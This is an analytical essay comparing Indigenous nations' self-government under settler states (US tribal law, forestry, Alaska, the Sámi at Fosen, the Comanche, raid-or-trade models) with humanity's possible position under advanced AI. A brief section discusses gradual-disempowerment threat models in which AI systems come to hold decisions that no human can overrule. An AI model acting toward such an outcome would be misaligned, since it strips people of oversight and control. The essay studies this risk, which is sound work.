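# What decides whether a weaker party keeps real self-government under a much stronger power: Indigenous nations, settler states and advanced AI

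## Indigenous nations, settler states and the question about AI

The Indigenous nations of North America, Australasia and the Arctic governed themselves long before Europeans arrived. Nearly all now live inside states they could not defeat in a war. Some still run their own courts, collect taxes and decide who may enter their land, while others kept a treaty, a title or a yearly payment but lost control of most decisions that shaped their lives. The question is what decides whether a party that cannot win a fight still governs itself.

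Much of the evidence comes from the United States. In 2026 its federal government recognizes 575 tribes, about 40 percent of them in Alaska, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Recognition of Tribes* (2026). Recognition means that the federal government deals with a tribe as a government. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency responsible for most of those dealings, lists many tribal powers in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A tribe may form its own government, make civil and criminal law, tax, decide who its citizens are, license businesses, zone land and keep outsiders off it. Like US states, it may not make war, conduct foreign relations or print money. Tribal lands range in size from the Navajo Nation's 16 million acres to a 1.32-acre cemetery in California.

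In *Myths And Realities of Tribal Sovereignty* (2004), the Harvard economist Joseph Kalt and the Harvard law professor Joseph Singer point out that the US army conquered few tribes in the field. Most tribes signed treaties, giving up almost all the land in the country in return for a federal promise to respect their rights in the remainder and to let them, not the states, govern it. Kalt and Singer therefore reject the common assumption that the United States ended the tribes' right to govern by conquering them. They acknowledge that the promise did not reliably restrain the federal government, which drafted tribal citizens into its armies, dissolved tribes and gave states authority over reservations when it wanted to. In that practical sense, they accept that a conquest took place.

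### Settler states, sovereignty and property

A settler state is founded by newcomers who come for the land, intending to stay, and who take most of it and become the majority. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are the main examples in the English-speaking world. British India was a different kind of colony, where a small number of officials and soldiers ruled a very large population, lived off its taxes and labor, and eventually went home.

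Taking land can mean taking property or taking sovereignty. Property is the right to use a piece of land, keep others off it, and sell it or give it away. Sovereignty is the power to make and enforce the law of a territory, including the rules about who may cross its borders. If a Canadian buys a house in the United States, the buyer owns the house and the ground under it, but Canada gains no authority over the land. American zoning rules, taxes and police still apply.

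When settlers in the American colonies bought Indigenous land, it was unclear whether they had only bought property inside another country or the colony had also gained territory, and each side could argue for the reading that suited it. Several such sales could also weaken a nation's control of the surrounding land, because it is hard to govern people who answer to another government's courts. Britain tried to settle the matter in 1763, and Congress followed in 1790, by allowing only the government to buy land from an Indigenous nation, and only in public. After that, a lawful sale moved the border as well as transferring ownership, and each nation had only one lawful buyer.

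Indigenous groups can have property without much sovereignty, or the reverse. In a 1971 settlement, Alaska Natives gave up claims to more than 360 million acres and received about 45 million acres and $962.5 million. Congress provided for new Native-owned corporations to manage these assets. As the Congressional Research Service notes, they are for-profit companies that generally cannot run a court or a police force, so they have a great deal of property but little sovereignty. On most reservations, by contrast, the federal government holds legal title to the land and the tribe governs it.

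Kalt and Singer test for sovereignty by asking who decides ordinary matters, such as taxes, whether to approve a casino, what the reservation high school teaches, and the speed limit on the road to tribal headquarters. Above all, they ask who decides how such decisions are made. They count a tribe as sovereign where it makes these decisions itself, rather than a non-Indian government.

### US policy since 1778

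Federal policy toward tribes has changed direction several times. The main periods overlap at the edges.

- 1778 to 1871, treaties. The United States made its first treaty with the Delawares, and the Senate went on to ratify about 370. Negotiators concluded at least 45 more that the Senate never approved. An article from the National Museum of the American Indian, American Indian magazine's *1871*, relates how the period ended: late in a session, Congress attached a ban on new treaties to a spending bill without a recorded vote, and asked no tribal leader for an opinion. Existing treaties stayed in force.
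- From 1830, removal. Congress authorized the president to offer eastern tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own, and paid for the move. When most Cherokees refused to go, the army marched them from Georgia to what is now Oklahoma.
- The nineteenth century, reservations. Tribes kept limited areas as permanent homelands, or the government assigned them such areas. Some reservations are remnants of a tribe's original territory. Others lie hundreds of miles from it.
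- 1887 to 1934, allotment. Under the Dawes Act the government cut reservations into private plots, usually of 40, 80 or 160 acres, and put the "surplus" up for sale. The National Library of Medicine's *1887*, part of a historical timeline, puts the loss by 1934 at more than 86 million acres, over 60 percent of the land that Native people still had.
- 1934, the Indian Reorganization Act. Congress stopped allotment, encouraged tribes to adopt constitutions and governments, and let the Secretary of the Interior acquire land for them.
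- The 1950s and 1960s, termination. Congress ended its recognition of about 109 tribes, with the aim of absorbing their members into the general population. In 1953 it also gave six states criminal jurisdiction, and some civil jurisdiction, over most of the reservations within their borders.
- From 1970, self-determination. President Richard Nixon rejected termination in a message to Congress. A 1975 act then allowed tribes to take over the running, and the funding, of federal programs for their own members.

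Tribes had far more say over their own affairs in 2000 than in 1900, although the United States had grown enormously stronger. A shift in the military balance therefore can't explain how they regained that power. Tribes had some part in the change. The National Library of Medicine's *1970* describes Nixon's speech as a sign to Native leaders that the administration was listening to their calls for self-determination, though the speech by itself changed nothing on the reservations.

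The federal government has nevertheless kept control over which tribes it recognizes. Congress gave the Lumbee Tribe of North Carolina partial recognition in 1956 and full recognition only in December 2025, in a defense bill. A tribe whose status Congress has terminated can regain it only through another act of Congress.

### Dependent nations, trust and plenary power

Three terms of US law recur throughout this history. "Domestic dependent nation" comes from Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1831. The term describes a people with its own government, inside the borders of the United States and under its protection. The Cherokees had asked the Court to stop Georgia from enforcing its laws on their territory. Marshall accepted that they were a state, with a government and treaties of their own, but held that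 they were not a foreign state and so could not bring the case in that form. He added that their relationship to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian", a comparison later courts relied on heavily.

The trust responsibility is the US government's legal duty to manage and protect the land, money and treaty rights it holds for tribes. Tribes can enforce parts of this duty in court, much as the heirs to an estate can sue its trustee. But being the trustee also gives the government control. Owners of some Indian land, for instance, can sell or mortgage it only with the approval of the Secretary of the Interior. Chief Justice Marshall compared tribes to wards and the United States to their guardian, but the Bureau of Indian Affairs now says that the government is a trustee of Indian property and not a guardian of Indians.

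Plenary power is the doctrine that Congress may regulate Indian affairs almost without limit, including by breaking treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Issues Overview, Resources, and Glossary* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that tribal sovereignty "exists only at the sufferance of Congress". Under the same body of law, tribes keep their existing powers until Congress acts, and states generally cannot restrict those powers. Tribes are therefore fairly well protected from state governments but have little legal defense against the federal government.

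Some judges think the doctrine of plenary power is wrong. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to reconsider *United States v. Kagama*, the 1886 decision that much of the doctrine comes from. In *Kagama* the justices upheld a law that brought serious crimes between tribal members into federal court. They reasoned that the tribes were weak and dependent, so the government had a duty to protect them, and that this duty gave it the power to rule them. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2025), joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented from the refusal in *Veneno v. United States*. He found no basis for plenary power in the Constitution and called it "a theory that should make this Court blush". The historical part of his argument is hard to rebut, since the *Kagama* Court itself dismissed the government's main constitutional argument as very strained. But a dissent does not change the law, so plenary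 power remains in force.

### Canada, New Zealand, Australia and Greenland

Other Indigenous peoples started from different legal positions. In Canada the Crown signed eleven numbered treaties between 1871 and 1921, covering the prairies and much of the north. Their written texts record a surrender of land in return for reserves, annual payments and continued hunting and fishing. In most of British Columbia the Crown took the land without a treaty. New Zealand has one founding agreement, the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, whose English and Māori texts differ. In the English text Māori chiefs cede sovereignty, while in the Māori text they cede something closer to governorship and keep their chiefly authority. Britain colonized Australia without a treaty, so Aboriginal peoples there had no official promise to appeal to, which makes Australia a useful check on how much a treaty matters. Courts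 in all three countries, Kalt and Singer observe, have since recognized Indigenous rights to land or resources that survive unless a government has explicitly extinguished them, but these rulings concern property more than self-rule.

Greenland is a different case because Danes never settled there in large numbers and Inuit remain the great majority. Denmark is much more powerful than Greenland but is not a settler state there. Greenlanders obtained home rule in 1979 and wider self-government in 2009 through negotiation and statute, while Denmark kept defense and most of foreign policy.

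### The question about AI

Some researchers expect AI systems to become better than people at most kinds of work, including governing and fighting. Humanity, or most of it, would then be the weaker party. People might keep their votes, their property deeds and a comfortable income while others made the decisions that mattered. Indigenous nations have up to four centuries of experience of living beside a power they could not defeat. The question is what that experience suggests about when a weaker party keeps control of its own affairs.

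The comparison depends on who the stronger party would be. It could be the AI systems, if they came to hold resources and make decisions that no human could overrule, or it could be the people, companies or states that command them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, write that the economic debate has mostly been about power concentrating in a small group of humans, and they ask readers to consider a handover to AI systems as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses AI that humans control. Through surveillance, prediction and persuasion, AI can shift power among people and institutions without acting independently, while working just as its operators intend. The paper reasonably cautions that concentrated power is not yet permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of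 correction would fail.

The history bears more directly on AI under human command, because both parties are then human, as they were in 1831. But people inside a government may find it hard to tell whether humans are still in command. A government might keep its ministers and elections while its officials relied on AI systems for advice, drafting and enforcement that none of them could check. The officials would formally command the systems, but it would be unclear whether they did so in practice.

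Gradual disempowerment is one path to such an outcome. Humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover and without anyone necessarily planning it. Most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe describe a rapid seizure of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which is critical of the newer scenarios, traces them through several works from 2025, including one by Krook, who foresees a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy. The likelihood of these scenarios is disputed.

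Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Their example of the relative form is the Indigenous peoples of North America. They write that modern tools and digital media have helped Native artists produce more elaborate work and spread cultural knowledge more widely, yet these cultures remain marginal within the states around them. The example covers only culture and leaves out the courts, taxes and land over which some of these nations have regained authority since 1970.

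## Self-government on paper and self-government in practice

Formal autonomy is self-government as set out in treaties, statutes, constitutions or court rulings. Practical autonomy is the power to make decisions about one's own affairs and have them carried out, whether or not a legal document grants it. Formal autonomy can be established by reading the documents, but establishing practical autonomy requires finding out what happened after a decision was made.

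Self-government on paper and self-government in practice can each exist without much of the other. Sámi reindeer herders in Norway won a unanimous Supreme Court judgment, but the wind turbines on their pastures kept operating. The Comanche controlled much of the southern Great Plains for over a century while Spain and the United States drew borders across the region.

The sociologist Stephen Cornell and the economist Joseph Kalt, who founded a Harvard research project on tribal economies in 1987, call self-government in practice "de facto sovereignty" (*Sovereignty and Nation-Building*, 1998). They ask who really decides how many trees to cut, how to spend the housing money, and whether a joint venture with an outside investor goes ahead. If the tribe does, it has de facto sovereignty.

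Kalt and Singer distinguish de facto sovereignty, or sovereignty in practice, from sovereignty by moral right (de recto) and by law (de jure). They think de facto sovereignty is what ultimately matters. They observe that many tribes now start governing even where their legal authority is unclear, for instance by enforcing environmental codes or placing children in foster care. Doing so can strengthen a tribe's position, because neighboring governments get used to dealing with it. It can also provoke a backlash that threatens the gains.

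### Five tests

A council may make a decision but have no staff to carry it out, or it may lose the power to decide a year later. Asking five questions identifies more of what can go wrong than asking only who decides.

1. Who decides? This means who has the last word, both on ordinary matters and on the rules for settling them. A body that only gives advice does not decide, and a council that needs someone else's signature decides only in part.
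2. Who carries the decision out? Somebody has to employ the foresters, police officers and clerks. If they answer to another government, they may ignore the council.
3. Who pays, and on what conditions? Outside money does not rule out self-government. Greenland's government, for example, relies on a large Danish grant and still runs its own schools and hospitals.
4. Who can reverse the decision? This could be a court, a minister or a legislature. It also matters how much a reversal would cost them.
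5. Can the weaker party refuse? If a project goes ahead after its owners or neighbors have said no, they had a right to comment and nothing more.

No US tribe fully passes the reversal test, because under the plenary power doctrine Congress can override any of them. Kalt and Singer describe tribal sovereignty as "substantial, albeit limited". Tribes differ more on the other four questions, and staff matter a great deal. In the 1990s the White Mountain Apache of Arizona reached an agreement with the US Fish and Wildlife Service that let the tribe manage its own forest under a conservation plan for endangered species. Cornell and Kalt attribute much of the tribe's success to its skilled forestry and wildlife departments. They argue that without these departments, the tribe's claim to manage endangered species would not have been credible.

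### Tribal forestry and the Bureau of Indian Affairs

Forestry comes close to a natural experiment because management of tribal timber changed hands while ownership stayed the same. For most of the twentieth century, the Bureau of Indian Affairs (BIA) managed and sold timber on tribal land as part of the government's trust responsibility. *Can Tribes Manage Their Own Resources?* (1991) likens the federal role to that of "the executor of a will, while the decedent is alive and well".

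The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 let tribes take over this work by contract, but the contracts changed who did the work more than who decided what it should be. Harris, Blomstrom and Nakamura (1995), in *Tribal Self-Governance and Forest Management at the Hoopa Valley Indian Reservation*, explain that a tribe with such a contract took on an existing BIA program at the BIA's level of funding and under its rules.

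Congress went further in 1988 with an experiment in "self-governance", which the Hoopa Valley Tribe of northern California was among the first to join. Under a self-governance agreement, or compact, a tribe could design its own program, set many of its own priorities and ask for exemptions from federal regulations, though federal statutes still applied. The tribe also needed BIA consent to move more than 30 percent of its funding for trust programs to other purposes. Each year tribal and federal officials reviewed whether trust assets were "in imminent jeopardy", meaning that the tribe's conduct threatened a significant loss. If they found such a threat, the federal government could step in directly, so it kept its reversal power but needed specific grounds to use it.

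In *Bureaucrats and Indians* (1992), the economists Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves studied whether the change of manager affected the results in tribal forests. They treated this as a principal-agent problem, in which an owner depends on a manager who has different interests. If a BIA forester sells timber too cheaply, the tribe loses money and the forester does not. A forester who works for the tribe has an employer with a direct interest in the price.

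*American Indian Self-Determination* (Cornell and Kalt, 2010) summarizes statistical research comparing 75 tribes. Among tribes that had taken over timber management, each high-skilled job that moved from the Bureau of Indian Affairs to the tribe raised output by 38,000 board feet and the price of the timber by 4.5 percent. A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and an inch thick. Better trees or overcutting can't explain the gain, because the comparison held log quality constant and the extra cutting stayed within the maximum sustainable harvest. Cornell and Kalt put the gain at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for a typical reservation forestry operation.

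The price effect looks like the more valuable part, based on a rough check using Harris and colleagues' figures for Hoopa. At the reservation's 1993 price for Douglas fir, 38,000 board feet would have brought in about $17,000. A 4.5 percent higher price on that year's whole harvest would have brought in about $169,000 more.

This is good evidence, but it has one serious weakness. Tribes chose whether to take over their forestry, and those that did may already have been better organized or more determined to earn money from timber, which would make the transfer look more effective than it was. Still, the forests and their legal ownership stayed the same, and the proposed mechanism is plausible. The result also fits the wider improvement in reservation economies after tribes gained more control.

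Tribes now usually manage their own forestry programs. Evergreen Magazine's *IFMAT-IV* (2023) covers a national review by the Indian Forest Management Assessment Team (IFMAT), an independent panel. The 41 tribes in the review ran 77 percent of their forestry programs themselves, under contracts or compacts. But IFMAT found that some Bureau of Indian Affairs (BIA) and tribal staff wrongly believe that self-governance tribes must follow the BIA's handbooks and manuals. Where staff act on that belief, a tribe has less autonomy in practice than the law allows.

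Congress has also considered a larger tribal role outside reservations. Murray and Riddle (2026) describe a bill that would let tribes carry out forestry on Forest Service land to which they have historical, cultural or geographic ties. The tribes would share in the management, but the land would remain federal.

### Alaska: land without jurisdiction

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 gave most Native land to for-profit corporations. Villages on former reserves could instead take full title to the reserve if they gave up the settlement money and their shares in a regional corporation.

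The Gwich'in villages of Venetie and Arctic Village took title to about 1.8 million acres, an area larger than Delaware. Their village corporations then transferred the land to a tribal government. In terms of land ownership, this was about as good a result as any Native community in Alaska got.

In 1986 Alaska hired a private contractor to build a school in Venetie, and the tribal government sent a tax bill for about $161,000. The state sued in federal court to stop the tribe from collecting it. The outcome depended on whether the land was "Indian country", the legal term for areas where tribal and federal law largely displace state law.

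The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Alaska in 1998. The justices held that land outside a reservation counts as Indian country only if the federal government set it aside for Indians as Indian land and still supervises it. Congress had designed the 1971 settlement to end that kind of supervision. The tribe could therefore keep trespassers off its land, as any owner could, but it had no governmental power to tax the contractor. Cornell and Kalt note that the ruling covered most Native land in Alaska.

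Venetie holds title to its own land, which a tribe in the lower 48 states might reasonably envy, since the federal government holds title to most reservation land. But federal title and supervision also bring reservation land within tribal jurisdiction. When the Gwich'in of Venetie left federal trusteeship, they lost that jurisdiction.

The ruling left Alaska's tribal governments in place, and they still decide who their members are and hear some family cases, such as custody disputes. The gap between owning land and governing it has since narrowed, but only because Congress chose in 2022 to affirm the tribes' criminal and civil jurisdiction over Indians present in their villages.

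### Constitutions that needed the Secretary's approval

Under the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, many tribes adopted written constitutions that created elected councils and listed their powers. On paper, the tribes gained a great deal. Cornell and Kalt describe the texts as boilerplate from the federal government. Until the 1970s, they write, self-rule mostly meant advising federal officials and complaining about their decisions.

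The approval clauses help explain why. The act itself required the Secretary of the Interior's approval for a tribe's constitution, any amendment to it, and the tribe's choice of lawyer. Many constitutions also required review of particular ordinances, such as taxes on nonmembers. Typically, the council had to submit the ordinance to the BIA superintendent on the reservation, who had ten days to approve or reject it. Even if the superintendent approved it, the Secretary often had 90 days to cancel it.

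The clause about lawyers was especially damaging because a tribe in a dispute with the Interior Department needed the Secretary of the Interior to approve the lawyer who would argue against the department. Congress did not remove the requirement until 2000.

The Navajo Nation voted against coming under the 1934 act and never adopted a constitution of this kind. When it taxed mining companies in the 1970s without the Secretary's approval, one of them sued. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that no federal law required the approval. The largest tribe without a constitution was therefore freer to tax than many tribes whose constitutions required approval. Those tribes had to keep seeking it or go through another federal process to amend the requirement.

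Approval clauses are only part of the explanation. The White Mountain Apache and the Oglala Sioux of Pine Ridge, South Dakota, had nearly identical constitutions, yet tribal businesses lasted on the Apache reservation and mostly did poorly at Pine Ridge. Cornell and Kalt trace part of the difference to how well the imported system fitted each people's older ideas about authority.

### Norway: a court victory and working turbines

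The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and northwestern Russia. Each of the three Nordic countries has an elected Sámi parliament. Norway's parliament for the Sámi opened in 1989 and distributes money for language and culture. The Norwegian government must consult it on matters that affect the Sámi, but the Sámi parliament cannot pass laws for a territory and does not decide who may build a power plant.

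Norway's energy authorities licensed two large wind farms, Storheia and Roan, on winter pastures on the Fosen peninsula. Sámi herders objected, but the companies built the farms while the case was in the courts, and both were running by 2020. In October 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the development violated the herders' right to enjoy their own culture under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It held that the licenses and the expropriation of the land were invalid.

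The judges did not order the turbines removed. The government took the judgment to mean that herding and wind power could continue side by side, and began looking for measures that would allow this. About 500 days after the ruling, young Sámi and other activists, including Greta Thunberg, blocked the entrances to government ministries in Oslo. The government then apologized to the herders and admitted that the violation was continuing, but the turbines kept running.

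The southern group of herders settled in December 2023 and the northern group in March 2024. The companies agreed to pay each group about 7 million kroner a year, and the state agreed to find more winter grazing land elsewhere. The southern group also gained the right to veto the wind farm's continued operation after its current license expires.

The Norwegian herders eventually got money and land on terms both groups consented to, and they would probably have got much less without the judgment. But they were bargaining over compensation for turbines already on their pasture, which had been built despite their refusal. The southern group's new right to refuse is valuable, but it will be of no use for about two decades.

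### The Comanche: control without recognized borders

The Comanche moved onto the southern plains in the early eighteenth century, became expert horsemen and drove out most of the Apache. By late in the century they controlled a large area of what is now Texas, Oklahoma and eastern New Mexico. They sold horses, hides and captives, raided Spanish settlements, and decided which outsiders could safely cross their country. The historian Pekka Hämäläinen calls this an empire.

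Spain claimed much of this territory but could not govern it. In 1785 and 1786 Spanish governors made peace with the Comanche in Texas and New Mexico, on terms that included regular gifts and access to markets. This gave the Comanche some recognition as an independent people, since a government does not usually make treaties with its own subjects, but Spain did not recognize a Comanche border. In 1819 Spain and the United States divided the region along the Red and Arkansas rivers, and the Comanche had no part in the negotiations.

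Around 1800 the Comanche would have passed all five tests, although they had almost no formal rights that a European court would have enforced. A people can therefore govern itself in practice without legal recognition. The case tells us less about how a weaker party can keep self-government, because the Comanche were then at least as strong as their neighbors on the southern plains. Their power depended on horses, bison, trade and the ability to raid. Epidemics, drought and the collapse of the bison herds destroyed most of that power, and in 1875 the US army forced the last independent bands onto a reservation. A treaty they had signed in 1867 did little to make up for the loss.

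### The cases compared

| Case | Who decides? | Who carries it out? | Who pays? | Who can reverse it? | Can the weaker party refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forestry under the BIA | Mostly the BIA | The BIA | Mostly the federal government | The Interior Department and Congress | Sometimes |
| Forestry under a 1975 Act contract | The tribe, within BIA rules | The tribe | The federal government, at BIA levels | The Interior Department and Congress | In part |
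| Forestry under a self-governance compact | The tribe, within federal law | The tribe | The federal government and the tribe | Congress, or the Interior Department if assets are in jeopardy | Mostly |
| Venetie after 1998 | The tribe as landowner; the state on taxing outsiders | The tribe and the state | The tribe and outside governments | Congress | Yes as a landowner, much less as a government |
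| 1930s constitutions with approval clauses | The council, with the Secretary's consent | Mostly the BIA | Mostly the federal government | The Secretary and Congress | Rarely |
| Fosen herders after 2021 | The Norwegian government | The government and the wind companies | The companies and the state | The government and parliament, within court rulings | Not during the current licenses |
| Comanche around 1800 | Comanche bands | Comanche bands | Hunting, trade, raiding and Spanish gifts | No outside power | Yes |

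### Is it all a matter of degree?

One could qualify almost every entry in the table, and a skeptic may conclude that the distinction between formal and practical autonomy is meaningless. Every government works under constraints. Norway follows treaties it might prefer to ignore, and Texas must obey federal law. Autonomy varies continuously between the Comanche in 1800 and a reservation under a BIA superintendent, with no natural point at which real self-government begins.

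The skeptic is right about the range, but formal and practical autonomy are separate scales, not two ends of one, so the conclusion does not follow. The Fosen herders' formal position improved greatly on a single day in 2021, but their pastures stayed as they were. The Swinomish Tribe in Washington State lost formal power over much of its reservation in 1989, when the US Supreme Court ruled that tribes generally cannot zone reservation land owned by non-Indians. Kalt and Singer relate how the tribe then regained a share in the decisions by writing a joint land-use plan with the surrounding county, which both have followed since 1996.

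The two scales affect each other. A court ruling can improve the terms of a later settlement, as it did at Fosen, and a legislature can come to recognize a power because a people has long used it. Both scales are worth tracking because a change in one may take years to show up in the other.

A harder problem is telling who is in charge when both sides agree. At Hoopa, loggers cut more than 1.1 billion board feet between 1948 and 1993, mostly while the BIA was sole manager, and the stock of marketable timber fell by about half. But Harris and colleagues found in the tribe's correspondence with the BIA that it generally supported the high harvests, so the totals alone are weak evidence of who made the decision. Approval clauses create a similar difficulty, because a council that expects the Secretary to reject a tax may never pass one, and then there is no veto on record.

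Disagreements between the tribe and the BIA are more informative about how much power the tribe had. The BIA began using chemical herbicides in Hoopa's young plantations in 1975 and stopped in 1977 because the tribe asked it to, which suggests that the tribe had some practical power even before it took over the forestry program. The tribe bore the cost of that choice, since clearing brush by hand is more expensive and untreated plantations grow below their potential. The BIA's sales of Port Orford cedar, a tree with religious importance for the tribe, suggest that the tribe's power was limited. At its peak the cedar was worth ten times as much as Douglas fir, and between 1967 and 1980 loggers cut more than six million board feet of it, probably without the active consent of the tribe's cultural leaders.

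## Bargaining power: when the stronger party negotiates and when it takes

Spain made peace with the Comanche in the 1780s because peace cost it less than war. The young United States made a similar calculation about the nations on its frontier. For about half a century it acquired most Indigenous land by treaty and purchase and went to war fairly rarely. Later it fought more, drove harder bargains and finally stopped making treaties.

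Leverage is whatever a weaker party can give, withhold or inflict that the stronger party cares about. Its value depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side can expect without an agreement. For most Indigenous nations on the frontier, the outside option was war.

### Why the early United States paid for land

In 1784 Congress discharged all but about 80 soldiers of the army that had won independence, then called for a regiment of 700 to guard the frontier. It had large debts and little revenue, and hoped to raise money by selling western land, which few settlers would buy during a war. Britain still held Canada, and Spain held Florida and Louisiana, so an Indigenous nation the Americans attacked could look for weapons and allies elsewhere. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, conclude that the Indigenous nations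 held the bargaining power in these years.

American leaders also knew how destructive such wars had been. *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (Kades 2000) collects the figures. In King Philip's War of the 1670s, Native forces damaged or destroyed over half the towns in Plymouth Colony, and about one in twelve of its men died. In 1763 the Great Lakes nations took most of the British forts in their region. In 1790 and 1791 an alliance of northern nations beat two American expeditions, and the second lost more than 600 soldiers.

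George Washington told Congress in 1783 that buying Indian land would cost less than fighting for it. Jefferson complained in 1792 that a few intruders on it could start a war costing other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". He thought it cheaper, and more just, to send soldiers against the intruders.

Kades argues that cost explains most of American policy. He thinks settlers and their governments would have been more brutal, or more humane, if either had cost them less. This explains why a government that wanted the whole continent still paid for land. It also implies that the payments were secure only while the nations could make war expensive.

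### The raid-or-trade model

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, turned this reasoning into an economic model. Each side compares a proposed deal with what it expects from fighting. Because war destroys lives, crops and money, there is usually a deal that both sides should prefer to fighting.

Suppose a nation and a settler state both want a valley worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would suffer losses of 20, win or lose. An even chance at 100 is worth 50, so after losses each can expect 30 from fighting. The nation will refuse any deal that leaves it less than 30. The settler state also wants at least 30, so it will let the nation keep up to 70. Any deal between those limits is better than war for both.

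Now suppose the settler state would win a war 95 times in 100, with losses from the fighting worth only 5. It can expect 90 from fighting, so the nation can get at most 10 by negotiating. If the nation's losses from the fighting would still be worth 20, it can expect minus 15 from war and would do better to give up the valley for nothing.

The most the nation can keep is its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the land, plus what the war would cost the other side. In the second case that is 5 plus 5. A people with no chance of winning can therefore still keep something if beating it would be expensive.

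Even when a deal is available, the sides may fight because they disagree about who would win. If both expect to win nine times in ten, no division of the valley satisfies both unless war is very costly. Negotiating also has costs, for instance when a nation has no leader who can commit all its members to a bargain. *Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso 2020) includes these costs in its version of the model, in which the sides trade only if avoiding war saves more than reaching a deal costs.

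The model gives a range of possible deals but does not predict where in that range the two sides will settle. Kades illustrates this with a small game in which a peaceful deal produces 10 units to divide. If the United States bargains hard and the nation gives way, the United States gets nine units and the nation gets one. If the nation bargains hard and the United States gives way, the nation gets seven. If neither gives way, they fight, and the United States gets two and the nation nothing. Each side therefore wants to convince the other that it will not back down.

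American negotiators had more experience than the chiefs they faced. Lewis Cass took part in 22 treaties between 1814 and 1832 and William Henry Harrison in 13 between 1803 and 1815, while a leading chief might negotiate two or three in a lifetime. The Americans also kept better records, knew more about the other side's strength and secretly bribed chiefs. When the Miami asked in 1809 for the price at which Americans sold land to one another, Harrison threatened to "extinguish the council fire" unless they accepted the substance of his terms. James Gadsden admitted that the 1823 treaty with the Seminoles was "in a degree a treaty of imposition".

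For this reason Kades calls the choice between raid and trade a false one, and sees a continuum from free exchange to open war. The objection is fair as a description of the treaties, but it does little to weaken the model, in which the threat of war already determines the terms. The model counts even the surrender of property under threat as a "trade".

### When taxpayers pay for the war

So far the example has treated the settler state as one person who gets the land and pays for the war. In reality, settlers got much of the land, while taxpayers elsewhere paid for much of the army.

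In the earlier example of an even fight, if taxpayers cover the settler state's whole cost of 20 but the settlers decide whether to fight, the settlers expect 50 from war instead of 30. The nation can then keep at most 50 instead of 70. It still expects 30 from fighting, so a deal remains possible, but on worse terms for the nation.

| | Settlers pay for an even fight | Taxpayers pay for an even fight | Settlers pay for a very unequal fight |
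|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers' chance of winning | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| What settlers expect from war | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| What the nation expects from war | 30 | 30 | −15 |
| What the nation can keep in a deal | 30 to 70 | 30 to 50 | 0 to 10 |

The decision-makers will prefer war to every deal only if something else also changes, for example if negotiation is too expensive or some people gain from the fighting itself. Suppose war would bring army officers promotions and larger budgets worth 25 to them. Settlers and officers together could then expect 75 from war, but only 70 from the best deal the nation would accept. If they control the decision, they will choose war, even though the country as a whole loses by it.

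Anderson and McChesney made a similar argument about the standing army. According to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a fierce attack on federal policy, they contrasted militia members, who had farms and trades to return to, with professional soldiers, who could benefit from war even when it hurt the population.

Candela and Geloso looked for settlers who would have to fight and fund any war themselves. They chose the Acadians, who lived in French settlements around the Bay of Fundy in what are now Nova Scotia and New Brunswick. France and Britain took turns claiming the area but barely governed it, so the Acadians paid almost no tax and could expect almost no military help. They lived in peace beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century, until British forces deported most of the Acadians in 1755. In Quebec, by contrast, the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers to a colony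 of 3,215 people in 1665, and the regiment campaigned against the Mohawks.

The comparison supports the argument, though there were other reasons for peace in Acadia. Candela and Geloso stress that much of the land the Mi'kmaq occupied was good for farming. But the Acadians mostly farmed tidal marshes drained with dikes, so they competed less directly with the Mi'kmaq than farmers clearing forest would have.

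Outside money does not always encourage war, but the danger is greatest when one group chooses war and another pays for it. Candela and Geloso note that between 1776 and 1867 Britain paid for the troops in its Canadian colonies and also mostly managed Indian policy there. Britain had a reason to restrain settlers because it would pay for the wars they started. Canada had fewer and milder conflicts than the United States in those years, and violence increased after Canadians took over.

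### Counting treaties and battles

Anderson and McChesney compared the number of treaties with the number of battles in each decade. According to the summary in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties ceased. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the mostly peaceful period slightly earlier, to about 1830.

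The pattern fits the argument about the army, which expanded for the Mexican War of the 1840s and again for the Civil War. Carlos and colleagues note that the army still had 25,000 soldiers after the Civil War demobilization, a third of them in the military division of Missouri.

However, these counts are weak evidence about the cause, because the frontier moved onto the Great Plains in the same decades. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that Anderson and McChesney also expected more fighting there because many Plains nations followed the bison, which made it harder to agree on who could sell what. Eastern nations mostly farmed land whose boundaries their neighbors recognized. The army grew as bargaining became more difficult, so the totals cannot show which mattered more.

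The treaty count also has problems. It falls to zero after 1871 because Congress banned new treaties, although land agreements continued under other names. And a treaty does not always mean peace. The army marched the Cherokees west under a treaty that only a minority faction had signed.

### Measuring harshness from the wording

Counting treaties also leaves out their terms, which Spirling tried to measure directly in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*. He collected about 600 treaties and later land agreements from 1784 to 1911 and used software to compare their language. He then used principal components analysis, a statistical technique, to find the main dimension along which the texts differed. It ran from conciliatory documents, with words like "peace" and "friendship", to harsh ones, with words like "relinquish" and "reservation".

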